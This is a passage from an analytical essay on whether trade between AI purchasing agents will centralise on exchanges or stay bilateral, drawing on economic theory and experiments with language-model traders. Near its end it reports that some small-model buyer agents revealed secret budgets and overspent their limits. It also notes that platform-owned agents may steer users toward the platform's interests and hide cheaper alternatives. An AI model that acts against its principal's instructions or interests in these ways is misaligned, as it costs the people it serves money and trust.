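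In Kranton's model, a bigger market weakens every relationship by making it easier to find strangers to trade with. If people need many different goods, a large enough market can destroy relationships altogether, even when everyone would be better off keeping them. Conversely, when most people trade through personal connections, strangers to trade with are hard to find, so the market stays small even if it would serve everyone better. Her examples are the !Kung of southern Africa, who stopped sharing goods once they could trade easily, and Cairo, where people need connections to get jobs and subsidized goods partly because so many others use connections. Since the outcome depends on where a society starts, early habits in agent commerce could last a long time.

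In Kranton's "market", buyers search for sellers one at a time, much as agents would when dealing directly with firms they don't know, rather than trading on an exchange with a single price. Her result is therefore a problem for the case for direct dealing, which relies on both easy search and the trust that comes with repeat business. When partners are easy to find, losing one matters less. Rothschild and colleagues themselves expect agents to bring more one-off purchases and fewer lasting relationships. Kranton also concludes that personal exchange is less likely when goods vary a lot and people seldom deal with each other. Both conditions fit custom jobs bought by an agent that shops around fairly well.

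A public reputation could replace some of this trust. Kranton mentions research on merchants in 12th- and 13th-century Europe, who relied on shared information about one another's conduct. Agents could check a similar record before every deal, but cheaters must not be able to escape it by changing identity. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a person banned from a platform can open new accounts. Possible remedies include digital IDs and the World Foundation's scheme for identifying people by their irises. Strangers who trade directly, without a shared price, may therefore still need a shared register of identities.

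### Why bonds and swaps still trade one to one

In finance, direct dealing can last even when the sums are huge and the traders are professionals. One reason is that some things trade too rarely for an exchange to work well. Aldridge notes that in prediction markets with order books, someone who wants to trade a little-used contract often finds nobody on the other side. Bond dealers, by contrast, will quote a price on request, and Aldridge cites evidence that electronic requests for quotes work even for bonds that seldom trade.

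*Over-the-Counter Markets* (Duffie, Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2005) treats trade outside exchanges as a search problem. An investor has to find a buyer, and the price he can get depends on how easily he could find another one. Dealers earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. In the model, spreads narrow when investors can find one another more easily or can reach several dealers. An agent that can contact every dealer at once should therefore get its principal a better price without an exchange.

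However, Duffie and colleagues also find that when there is only one dealer, easier access to that dealer widens spreads. This is presumably because other investors go to the dealer too, leaving fewer of them to trade with directly. An agent that can reach only one company's marketplace would be in much the same position.

Bilateral markets can also last while serving some customers badly. Aldridge cites a study of municipal bonds in which the smallest customers paid the largest markups. When a reporting system called TRACE began publishing the prices of corporate bond trades, trading costs fell. Customers also don't always shop around when they can. Buyers of one type of credit derivative typically ask only a few dealers for quotes. Some have relationships to maintain. Another reason is the "winner's curse", in which a dealer who wins a request sent to many rivals has reason to fear that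 it misjudged the price.

Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between online sellers, and it largely didn't. When products differ, easier search can raise prices. Agents that are good at finding the closest match for each buyer might strengthen this effect.

### When haggling works as well as an exchange

For a uniform good such as a computing hour, direct dealing has to compete with the exchange on price. Haggling may match the exchange price if traders are numerous, anonymous and endlessly patient, and if there is no uncertainty about overall supply and demand. Neeman and Vulkan cite Gale (2000), who shows that haggling cannot reach the exchange outcome if traders are even slightly impatient or if there is any such uncertainty.

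To see why patience matters, suppose everyone knows that computing hours would clear at $5. A buyer who loses nothing by waiting can refuse a seller who asks for $5.10, because sooner or later another will accept $5. A seller who loses nothing by waiting can likewise refuse $4.90. But if each day's delay costs the pump maker 20 cents, a seller who knows this can ask for nearly $5.20 and still get the sale.

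Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents have less reason than people to hurry a negotiation, because agents are limited by computing power rather than time. But that patience would help the pump maker only if it knew earlier that it would need a simulation and could start negotiating then.

Software can trade anonymously too, by using a new identity for each deal. People have traded anonymously with some success. Disney, for example, bought the land for Walt Disney World this way so that the owners wouldn't raise their prices. But reputation depends on a lasting identity. A client who is about to hand over 10,000 confidential recordings probably needs to know the other party's reputation, while a buyer of computing hours can perhaps do without it, since it's easy to check whether a processor is running.

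The hardest condition to meet is the absence of aggregate uncertainty. The agents could remove this uncertainty by asking every buyer and seller what they want and adding up the answers, but that would mean building most of an exchange.

So haggling between agents won't exactly match the exchange, but it could come close where delays cost little and demand is fairly predictable.

### The cost of keeping a limit secret

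Cheap computing doesn't remove every transaction cost. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes private information as a fundamental transaction cost in Coase's sense. It cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's (1983) theorem that some worthwhile trades fail when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private.

Suppose an hour of computing has some value to a buyer and some cost to a seller, with each amount between $0 and $10 equally likely for both. Each privately writes down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer has a reason to bid less than the hour is worth to him, because every extra cent he bids adds half a cent to the price of trades he would have made anyway. The seller has a similar reason to ask for more than her cost.

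This game has an equilibrium in which both sides follow simple linear rules, and neither can gain by changing theirs alone:

buyer's bid = ⅔ × value + $0.83

seller's ask = ⅔ × cost + $2.50

The bid reaches the ask only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $2.50, a quarter of the range.

| Value to buyer | Cost to seller | Bid | Ask | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9 | $3 | $6.83 | $4.50 | Trade at $5.67 |
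| $8 | $5 | $6.17 | $5.83 | Trade at $6.00 |
| $7 | $5 | $5.50 | $5.83 | No trade, $2 of surplus lost |
| $4 | $6 | $3.50 | $6.50 | No trade, nothing lost |

To find the total loss, rescale the range to run from 0 to 1 and let *g* be the gap between value and cost. Positive gaps of size *g* have a density of 1 − *g*, so the average surplus per meeting is

with every worthwhile trade: ∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6

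with only the trades that happen: ∫ from ¼ to 1 of *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64

The second figure is 27/32 of the first, or about 84%. A meeting produces $1.41 on average instead of $1.67. Only nine in every 16 worthwhile trades go ahead, but the ones that fail are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no voluntary, unsubsidized method does better on average in this uniform case.

Getting both sides to be fully honest would require a large subsidy. The buyer will state his true value only if doing so can't raise the price he pays. One way to ensure this is to charge him the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value. If the hour is worth $8 to him and costs her $5, he pays $5, she gets $8, and someone else has to supply the missing $3. That subsidy equals the entire surplus from the trade, and in this example any method that completes every worthwhile trade needs at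 least as large a subsidy on average.

More rounds of haggling don't help, because of the revelation principle. Aldridge explains that traders could reach the equilibrium outcome of any bargaining process by telling the truth to a program that played their strategies for them. Since the theorem rules out every such program, it also rules out every sequence of offers and counteroffers. Buying a better agent for only one side isn't enough either. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which uses this setting to test language models, notes that completing worthwhile trades depends on both agents' strategies together.

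Real bargainers often follow something like the simple split-the-difference rule. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) studied seven settings, including used cars, rickshaw rides and tariff talks. In all of them, people favored offers halfway between the two most recent ones.

The loss need not be 16%, however. If everyone knows that the hour is worth at least $6 to the buyer and costs the seller at most $5, they can agree on $5.50 every time. The theorem also covers only one buyer and one seller. A buyer who fails to agree with a seller whose cost is $5 may find one whose cost is $3 a minute later, and agents make it much easier to find another seller.

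### Agents that can prove what they say

The theorem assumes that traders can't prove their figures to each other, but agents might be able to, at least in part. Hadfield and Koh point out that one agent could read another's source code before acting. They cite work showing that such programs can cooperate even in a one-time prisoner's dilemma, where each player normally does better by betraying the other. Two agents might similarly agree to reveal their limits at the same moment and split the difference. If those limits were the buyer's true value and the seller's true cost, every worthwhile trade would go ahead.

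But an agent's code and instructions reveal only what its principal told it. A pump maker that values the hour at $7 could tell its agent to pay no more than $5.50, and a supplier with a cost of $5 could tell its agent to accept no less than $5.83. Two honest agents would compare these limits and correctly conclude that there was no deal. The result is the same as in the third row of the table, except that the principals now do the misreporting. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which principals first choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain. A principal often gains by sending an agent that is less eager to agree than the principal is. If both do so, they can lose the surplus that each wanted a larger share of.

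Outside evidence may work better. The pump maker's agent could show a signed quote of $6 from another supplier to prove that it doesn't need to pay more. The supplier could show its electricity bill, but the main cost of selling an hour may be losing the chance to sell it to someone else, which is harder to document. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that sellers that set a different price for each buyer can use verifiable evidence to show that their restraint is real, but only "inside a clearly defined boundary". For example, a seller might prove that its pricing agent never saw a customer's purchase history, but not that nobody at the company looked at it before writing the agent's instructions.

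Even if agents could prove exactly what a good is worth to them, that wouldn't stop eager traders from leaving for an exchange. Proof would save the trades that fail because agents keep those values secret, but if each buyer and seller split the difference, the buyers who value the good most would still pay the most.

### When every agent contacts everyone

If agents make it easy for one buyer to contact suppliers, they make it easy for every buyer. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications: once AI can write a customized cover letter with almost no effort, employers may get so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. The same could happen with requests for quotes. If 1,000 buyers' agents each ask 50 of 1,000 suppliers for a quote before making one purchase, suppliers prepare an average of 50 quotes for every sale.

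Strange Loop Canon also simulated this problem. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Customers received about ten answers for every 48 they had received before. These figures depend on how much work it takes to answer a request. A supplier's agent could probably quote for a standard computing hour with almost no work, but somebody has to listen to sample recordings before pricing the labeling job.

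Agents may also have good reason to negotiate several deals at once. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) studies markets such as freight brokering, where traders first negotiate in pairs and a matching procedure then decides who deals with whom. The procedure can discard an agreed deal if one side has a better one elsewhere, so an agent can negotiate good prices and still end up without a deal. The obvious protection is to negotiate with more partners, which adds to the congestion.

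*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites earlier research showing that platforms can restore the lost welfare by limiting or redirecting applications. But this requires someone who can see all the applications, and nobody can when agents deal directly. Strange Loop Canon recovered most of the loss by adding an exchange with prices, so that agents no longer had to message every contractor.

Suppliers could also charge for quotes without a central venue. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge software that crawls their pages, and Shahidi and colleagues expect similar charges elsewhere. At ten cents a quote, a client with a $20,000 labeling job could still ask 100 contractors. An agent buying a $5 hour of computing would ask only a few suppliers and would sometimes miss the cheapest one. That would give its principal more reason to use an exchange.

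## The case that trade will split among rival venues and platforms

The New York Stock Exchange handles only about a quarter of the trading in the shares it lists, according to *Strategic Fragmented Markets* (Babus and Parlatore, 2021). The rest goes to 12 other exchanges and 30 private electronic venues, even though the case for a single exchange should be especially strong for shares in large companies, which are about as uniform as goods get. Economists call this division of trade in the same good "fragmentation". Regulators in the US and Europe have encouraged it to make exchanges compete, but several models suggest that trade would split even without their help. Whether agent commerce splits will probably depend most on the size of each market and who owns the agents.

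### How a group can gain by leaving

Peivandi and Vohra argue that, outside a few special cases, it is "inevitable" that a centralized market will fragment. In a 2017 draft of the paper, they assume away the usual explanations. The traders in their model all want one unit at the same time, don't care whom they deal with and have no special information about the good's quality. Each trader's only private information is their own value or cost.

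In the model, someone invites a group of traders to leave the exchange for a new market with its own rules. If everyone invited accepts, they trade there; otherwise, they all go back to the exchange. Only traders with certain values or costs would accept, so each of them can learn something about the others.

Suppose a buyer and a seller could trade an hour of computing, and the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. The existing venue has a fixed price of $7. An organizer offers a side deal in which the buyer pays $5, the seller gets $4.80 and the organizer keeps 20 cents. Any buyer who values the hour at more than $5 will accept. The seller would get less than $7, but she knows that the side deal happens only if the buyer values the hour at $5 or more, and only 60% of such buyers would pay $7. If her cost is $1, she expects to make $3.60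 at the existing venue (60% of $6) and $3.80 from the side deal. Any seller with a cost below $1.50 would likewise accept the side deal.

A fixed price of $5 would have been safe. If an organizer tried to undercut it by charging the buyer $4.50, a seller with no costs would expect about $4.55 from staying, because 91% of the buyers who would pay $4.50 would also pay $5. The organizer can't match that without losing money. The venue is safe from side deals at higher prices for the same reason.

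Peivandi and Vohra show that, under fairly standard conditions, a fixed price is safe if it lies between two limits. The lower limit is the price the most eager buyer would offer if he could dictate it, and the upper limit is the price the most eager seller would ask if she could. In this example both are $5, so no other price is safe. An operator therefore has to know a good deal about its customers to choose a safe price. With only two traders, a venue that keeps a margin between the buyer's and seller's prices is never safe, because a rival can offer a smaller margin.

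A more flexible rule doesn't necessarily help. The midpoint bargaining game described earlier does as well on average as any voluntary, unsubsidized method can, but it completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $2.50. A buyer who values the hour at $6 and a seller with a cost of $4 therefore don't trade, even though both could gain.

Peivandi and Vohra treat this game as a small double auction and design a side market for traders like these two. In dollars, the buyer pays $5.31 and the seller gets $4.69 if the trade goes ahead, which happens with a probability of seven in 12. The side market attracts buyers with values between $5.31 and $6.56 and sellers with costs between $3.44 and $4.69. The $6 buyer expects to gain 40 cents there, compared with about 6 cents from facing the same sellers in the auction. Buyers with higher values stay in the auction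 because they would lose too much if the side deal fell through. The middling traders therefore leave and the eager ones stay, the reverse of what happens when haggling unravels.

With many traders, the result is weaker than the word "inevitable" suggests. Peivandi and Vohra prove that for any exchange that follows a fixed rule, never runs at a loss and makes honest bidding the best policy, there is at least one pattern of values and costs under which a group would gain by leaving. For example, McAfee's auction sometimes cancels the least valuable worthwhile trade, and if the buyer and seller could foresee this, they would do better to trade with each other outside the exchange. But the proof relies on patterns in which traders know one another's values almost exactly, so it doesn't show that a group would gain under the patterns most common in practice. In some double auctions, no group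 would gain by leaving if people bid in the right way, so an exchange's rules alone don't determine whether its traders will stay.

### What the people who leave can set up

Neeman and Vulkan prove that no group can leave a large exchange without hurting at least one member of the group, but their proof doesn't rule out a split among rival exchanges. It assumes that traders who leave can only negotiate directly or wait. They can't start a second exchange or agree on a fixed price, either of which would spare eager traders the bad prices they get by haggling.

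The size of the exchange matters at least as much as the rules a departing group can write. On a large exchange, a buyer and a seller together keep all but a small amount, *ε*, of the surplus they could create by trading with each other elsewhere. Users of a new venue can therefore gain at most *ε* per pair on average, whatever its rules, and *ε* shrinks toward zero as the exchange grows. Peivandi and Vohra likewise find that the organizer's profit falls as the number of traders rises, although it reaches zero only in an infinitely large market. The two results are compatible because traders can gain by leaving a small exchange if they can write their own rules, but have little to gain by leaving a huge one.

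The calculation also depends on the cost of setting up a venue, which AI agents lower. Drafting rules and telephoning 40 firms to earn 20 cents a trade wouldn't be worth a person's time, but an agent could draft the rules and contact the firms in seconds. It could also make its offer conditional on everyone's acceptance, as the model requires. Peivandi and Vohra point out that the organizer could be one of the traders, who would make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

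This is most likely to matter in thin markets, such as the market for an hour on a particular kind of processor next Thursday afternoon. An agent that has bought from the same dozen suppliers for a year may also know their costs fairly well, which is close to the conditions in the proof. But these side markets probably wouldn't last, because if one agent can set up a venue with a 20-cent margin, another can undercut it with a 10-cent margin.

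### An owner who charges leaves room for others

An exchange's owner normally wants to make money. Neeman and Vulkan concede that if the owner buys at one price and sells at a higher one, some trade will stay off the exchange. They cite Rust and Hall's *Middlemen versus Market Makers* (2003), which models competition between such an exchange and private dealers.

The market maker in the model posts public prices at which anyone can buy or sell. Middlemen quote prices privately, and a trader can contact only one of them per period. In the main example, waiting a period reduces the gain from a trade by a sixth, and neither the market maker nor the most efficient middleman has any costs. On a scale from $0 to $10, the market maker buys at $3.89 and sells at $6.11. The middlemen all offer slightly better prices, selling at $5.83 on average.

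| Buyer's value | Gain from the market maker now | Expected gain from a middleman next period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $9.00 | $2.89 | $2.64 |
| $6.50 | $0.39 | $0.56 |

The $9 buyer goes to the market maker because he would lose more by waiting than he would save. The $6.50 buyer would lose less by waiting, so he looks for a middleman. The market maker ends up handling 56% of the trade and the middlemen 44%.

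The market maker still makes trading more efficient. When everyone has to search for a middleman, traders and middlemen together get only 59% of the surplus that a perfect market would create. After the market maker enters, the total, including its profit, rises to 90%, and the middlemen's average margin falls by about half. Competition from the middlemen also limits the market maker's prices. Without them, it could buy at $2.50 and sell at $7.50. If even the best middleman had costs of more than about $3.10 per trade, the market maker would drive them all out.

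In Rust and Hall's model, the market maker's share of trade settles at about half as the costs of searching and trading fall toward zero, so agents that lower these costs would not tip the balance toward the central venue. By then everyone charges almost the same price, so the split hardly matters to traders. It could still matter to an overseer who sees only the market maker's half.

Middlemen sometimes keep a central venue from forming. Many steel products are at least as standardized as wheat, but more than 5,000 "service centers" in the US sold steel at privately negotiated prices when Rust and Hall wrote. Enron and two online marketplaces, e-STEEL and MetalSite, had entered the market in 1998 but had not won a significant share. A steel middleman said that if he posted his prices online, competitors "would undercut my prices by a few pennies". In government bonds, by contrast, the brokerage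 Cantor Fitzgerald began showing dealers one another's prices on screens in 1972 and soon dominated the market.

Platforms that sell less uniform goods face similar competition. *Coexistence of Centralized and Decentralized Markets* (2021) gives the example of Carvana, which sells used cars online and must set its prices knowing that people can still search private ads. An agent could check Carvana's price and then ask 50 private sellers to beat it, and Carvana would earn nothing from any resulting deal with those sellers.

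### When buyers prefer a smaller market

Traders also have reasons other than fees to avoid the biggest venue. In Babus and Parlatore's model, each investor chooses a dealer before knowing exactly how much they will value an asset. Each dealer trades with the investors who chose it, and the dealers then trade among themselves.

Customers can benefit from using a dealer with many other customers, because any one order moves the price less and some may want to sell when others want to buy. But if they all want to buy, they compete for whatever the dealer will supply, and the dealer gets better terms. Suppose every firm that uses computing time needs it on Friday, before the same filing deadline. The pump maker might then do better with a dealer that has nine other customers than with one that has 30, even though its own order would raise the price more.

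For this reason, Babus and Parlatore find that trade can stay split among dealers only if investors' valuations are very similar. In one example, three dealers with six, six and 16 investors can coexist only if the correlation between valuations is between 0.895 and 0.897, where 1 means that everyone agrees. A small change in the correlation could therefore end this uneven split, while equal splits last over a wider range. The split also depends on the dealers' market power. If there are so many dealers that none can affect the price when they trade among themselves, investors always prefer a larger group, and the split disappears.

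Agents might make this kind of split more common. If many firms use the same AI model to judge what an hour of computing is worth, their valuations will probably be more alike than if each firm asked its own staff. The link to agents is only an inference from the economic model, which is not about AI.

Investors would all be better off in one central market, but no investor gains by moving alone from one dealer to another. Dealers, however, sometimes earn more when trade is divided.

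### Dividing an order among exchanges

In *Market Fragmentation*, Chen and Duffie (2020) describe how splitting trade among exchanges can help traders, provided each trader can use all the exchanges at once.

Imagine five firms that have bought computing time in advance and ended up with different amounts. They would all be best off sharing it equally, but a firm with 100 hours more than the average holds some back, because selling them would push down the price of everything it sells. With a second exchange, it can sell some hours there without lowering the price on the first. If the firms know how many hours there are in total, the share of its excess that each firm keeps is

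share kept = 1 / (1 + *E*(*N* − 2))

where *E* is the number of exchanges and *N* is the number of firms. With one exchange, the firm in the example keeps 25 of its 100 extra hours. With two it keeps about 14, and with three it keeps 10.

If the firms don't know the total, there can be too many exchanges, though any number above one is still better than one. Each firm must submit orders to each exchange before it knows how much it will buy or sell on the others, so it may end up trading too much. The best number of exchanges depends on how much the firms' holdings vary compared with the orders of other people who trade whatever the price. With ten firms and equal variation in both, Chen and Duffie's formula gives 13 or 14 exchanges.

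The benefit of extra exchanges can disappear if some traders know more than others about what the good is worth. Suppose one firm learns that a supplier's machines keep failing. It would use the extra exchanges to sell more of that supplier's machine hours before anyone else found out, and those sales wouldn't put the hours to better use.

Studies of stock markets give mixed results, as Chen and Duffie acknowledge. One found that trading in American shares was faster and cheaper when more venues handled them, but others found that splitting trade hurt trading in small companies' shares. When the European exchange operator Euronext merged two sets of orders for the same shares in 2009, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Splitting trade could also harm agent commerce, where many goods will presumably be thinly traded, as small companies' shares are.

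Brokers already use software to divide share orders among exchanges, and agents could do the same with orders for computing hours. Trade would then be split among venues, but every trader could still reach all of them.

### Whose agent it is

That assumes an agent can go wherever its principal would want it to. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between "bring-your-own" agents, which a user takes from one platform to another, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. (One of the five authors, Andrey Fradkin, worked for Amazon at the time.)

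A bring-your-own agent makes it easier to switch platforms. It keeps the user's preferences and history, so someone who is unhappy with Amazon can send the same agent to Walmart without explaining everything again, or have it compare the two. But it has access to less of each platform's data than the platform's own agent does, and a platform may slow it down or block it. If the agent's memory can't move to a competitor, the user may become locked in to the agent's provider instead.

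Switching is harder with a bowling-shoe agent, because what it has learned about the customer stays with the platform, and it may never mention that the same headphones cost less elsewhere. Shahidi and colleagues warn that it may also steer people toward whatever suits the platform. Its advantages are that it takes little effort to set up and can use tools and data that the platform doesn't share with outsiders. A specialist agent that a platform builds for its own site may well do the best job there, but it also ties customers to that site most closely.

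Platforms also have mixed incentives to let customers bring their own agents. Doing so saves the platform computing and reduces its legal liability, but it also loses information about how people shop and opportunities to influence what they buy. Shahidi and colleagues add that customers may avoid an agent they don't trust, which limits how far a platform can use its own agent to its advantage. Even so, a large platform could require everyone to use its agent. Disputes about agents' access to particular shops have already begun.

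Nearly all the earlier arguments assume that traders know about the alternatives and are free to take them, which may not hold when a platform controls a trader's agent. The organizer of a side market can't invite the pump maker if the pump maker's only agent belongs to a platform that ignores the invitation. Platform agents therefore discourage small groups from breaking away, but they also keep customers of rival platforms apart. Trade could end up split among a few large venues, with few traders moving between them.

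### What pulls trade back together

The usual argument against a split is that traders attract more traders. Sellers go where the buyers are, which gives more buyers a reason to go there. Economists call this a network effect, and Peivandi and Vohra accept that it is a strong argument for a single venue. Chen and Duffie cite a 1989 paper in which Marco Pagano shows that traders tend to gather wherever it is easiest to trade.

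Splitting a market loses trades because some buyers and sellers who could have traded end up at different venues. Suppose ten buyers and ten sellers each pick one of two venues at random, and any buyer would trade with any seller. One venue may get six buyers and four sellers, which leaves two buyers there and two sellers at the other venue without a partner. On average, about 8.2 trades take place instead of ten, a loss of 18%. With 1,000 buyers and 1,000 sellers, the loss is less than 2%. Size makes leaving less attractive, as the comparison with Neeman and Vulkan showed, but it also reduces the share of trades lost once a split has happened. A very large market could therefore stay in one piece or in two for a long time, and rules or fees might decide which.

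A venue's cost per trade can also fall as volume grows. Rust and Hall note that market making may then be a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve everyone at lower cost than several could. A single venue also makes it easier for traders to offset what they owe against what they are owed.

Agents could help the investors in Babus and Parlatore's model return to a central market. The investors could use conditional orders to leave their dealers together, just as traders could use them to start an exchange. The dealers would have reason to resist, and they might succeed if they supplied the investors' agents.

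Network effects are weaker when people can use several venues at once. Chen and Duffie point out that most models in which fragmentation is harmful restrict traders to some of the venues. An agent that can reach all of them doesn't have to choose the busiest, so a new exchange can get the agent's business without persuading anyone to leave the old one. The agent also helps keep prices similar across venues by buying wherever the good is cheapest. An agent that works on only one platform can't do this, and its principal has to care how many other people use that platform. Network effects would then favor whichever platform is already the largest.

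## What experiments with language-model agents show

Researchers have run a fair number of markets in which language models do all the buying and selling. When the good is uniform, agents miss fewer worthwhile trades in a call market than when they haggle in pairs. This is some support for exchanges, but the kind of exchange matters, because one model did much worse in a continuous double auction than by haggling. The experiments provide little evidence about where agents would choose to trade, because researchers made that choice in every one described here.

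### One market, five sets of rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) compared five sets of trading rules in an otherwise identical market. Four buyers valued a unit of the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent could trade once per period. The maximum total surplus is 120, from three trades, and any price from 65 to 70 clears the market. The agents knew their own value or cost and the results of earlier periods, but not the clearing price. Each market used a single model, and Chupilkin ran ten markets of five periods each for every combination of model and rules.

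In the call market, everyone submitted one sealed price. In the posted-offer market, sellers named prices and each buyer picked one or passed. In the posted-bid market, the buyers named the prices. In the continuous double auction, each agent took one turn per period, in random order. In bilateral bargaining, a program paired buyers and sellers at random, and each named one price. They traded if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

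The table shows the percentage of the possible surplus that the agents realized.

| Rules | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call market | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Posted offers | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
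| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Every model did better in the call market than in bargaining, by at least 19 percentage points. Results in the continuous auction were mixed. Claude Sonnet did better there than in any other venue, but Gemini's agents realized less than half as much surplus as they did in bargaining. If Gemini's agents could choose between those two venues, they would have good reason to keep bargaining.

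The figure for bargaining is low for two reasons. First, random pairing sometimes matches an eager buyer with an expensive seller, so even if every pair with a worthwhile trade had completed it, the average surplus would have been 101.25 out of 120, or about 84%. Second, many pairs failed to agree, which lowered the result by another 28 points. Each side named a single price and couldn't respond to the other's, which made agreement much harder than in real haggling, where a buyer who hears "70" can counter with "65". Gemini's 81% is close to the 84% ceiling, probably because its agents named prices near their true limits, which would also explain its perfect score in the call market.

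So the experiment makes agents look worse at haggling than they are, but counteroffers alone wouldn't bring haggling up to the level of the call markets. Even perfect haggling with random partners would produce less than the average call market did, and much less than GPT-5 or Gemini produced in theirs. Agents would also have to find the right partners.

In the experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, human sellers whose units all cost the same to produce kept posting prices, because competition in the auction left them almost nothing. When Chupilkin's seller agents posted prices, they set them so low that buyers took 83.7% of the realized surplus. The sellers got roughly 11% of the possible surplus, compared with more than 44% in the call market. Agents that price like this would be better off on the exchange. But costs in Chupilkin's market rise from one seller to the next, and human sellers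 also moved to the auction when their costs rose. Chupilkin's experiment did not test the harder case for exchanges, in which every computing hour costs about the same to supply.

Chupilkin used only one set of values and costs, with short prompts, and warns against treating the percentages as stable traits of the models.

### Holding out for another cent

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the continuous double auction. It repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, in which people's prices moved toward the market-clearing level within a few rounds. The new version had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with price limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so the market clears at $2 with six trades. The sixth trade creates no surplus, because the buyer and seller both have limits of $2. Each round lasted up to 300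 turns. On each turn, a randomly chosen agent could make an offer, which counted only if it improved on the best one so far.

None of the three models fully settled at the clearing price in five rounds. GPT-5.4 mini came closest. Its agents realized 79% of the possible surplus in the first round and 91% in the fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 83% to 72%, and GPT-5.4 rose from 47% to 67%. Even with GPT-5.4 mini, fifth-round prices typically missed the $2 clearing price by about 12%, compared with 3.5% for Smith's human traders. Struski and colleagues were surprised that the smallest model did best, but they hadn't designed the experiment to compare models by size.

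GPT-5.4's agents did poorly mostly because they usually refused to accept an offer until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. With all three models, the vast majority of new offers beat the previous one by a single cent. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap one cent at a time takes about 100 turns, so a 300-turn round has time for about three such trades. GPT-5.4's agents averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round. Gemini's agents accepted offers sooner, when the gap was still about 50 cents on average.

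Struski and colleagues concede that longer rounds might have produced more trades, though they consider slowness a drawback in itself. An exchange could also require each new offer to improve on the last by at least ten cents, which would close the same gap in ten turns. Chupilkin's continuous auction prevented this kind of haggling by giving each agent one turn per period, and GPT-5 realized 89% of the surplus. The two experiments also used different models and values, so the comparison is only suggestive.

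The success of Gode and Sunder's randomly bidding programs made it plausible that an exchange could work well with mediocre agents. That may still be true, but agents clever enough to hold out for a better price can do worse than random bidders, which at least make trades by chance. This matters for Neeman and Vulkan's theorem, which assumes that a buyer and a seller on a large exchange keep nearly all the surplus they could create together. With GPT-5.4's agents in this auction, the buyer and seller would keep far less, and eager traders might have no reason to move to the exchange.

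### Barter compared with money and an exchange

The result that most strongly favors an exchange comes from a blog post by Imas and Krishnan. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. When the agents could only barter, fewer than half got what they wanted once the group reached eight to 12 agents. Adding a central planner or letting agents write IOUs helped slightly. The IOUs never became a currency, even though the agents said in conversation that this would be sensible. When Imas and Krishnan gave the agents money and an exchange where they could post bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100%.

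This result is weaker evidence for exchanges than it looks, because the experiment introduced money and the exchange together. Barter is hard because the owner of the thing you want has to want the thing you have. With 12 agents and random wants, the chance of that is one in 11. Otherwise, someone has to arrange a longer chain of swaps. Money removes this problem with or without an exchange. An agent with apples can sell them to anyone who wants apples and use the cash to buy a chicken from anyone who has one.

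The experiments lack a comparison in which agents have money but still deal one to one. Everyone in the dispute over where agents will trade assumes that agents will have money, so they would need this comparison. The exchange also didn't have to discover prices, at least in the run with eight agents, where prices stayed fixed throughout. Its main service there was relaying messages, with 23 coming in and 23 going out. That is much less traffic than eight agents would create by approaching one another separately, and the saving grows with the number of traders.

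### What agents give away

Eager traders have more reason to leave direct negotiation if their agents can't keep a price limit secret. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate for up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. Buyers' agents were told not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many did when the seller's agent asked. The seller's agent then aimed for that figure, and some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price.

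Buyers with bigger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a difference of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. This fits the theorem's assumption that a buyer who is willing to pay more tends to pay more. But part of the difference is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the wholesale cost can close a deal only at a deep discount. Paying more than a public list price is better evidence for the assumption, but the stronger models in the experiment, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, never did so. This suggests that eager traders will have less reason to move to an exchange as agents improve.

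Weak agents also broke their instructions. Buyers using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over budget in about 12% of cases. An exchange that knows the principal's limit can block such a bid, as Chupilkin's program did by lowering any bid above the buyer's value.

If secrets are hard to keep, agents might do better by disclosing everything. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Should Know What?* with ten models, some much newer than those in the other experiments. In one setting, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single sealed price. A program matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices.

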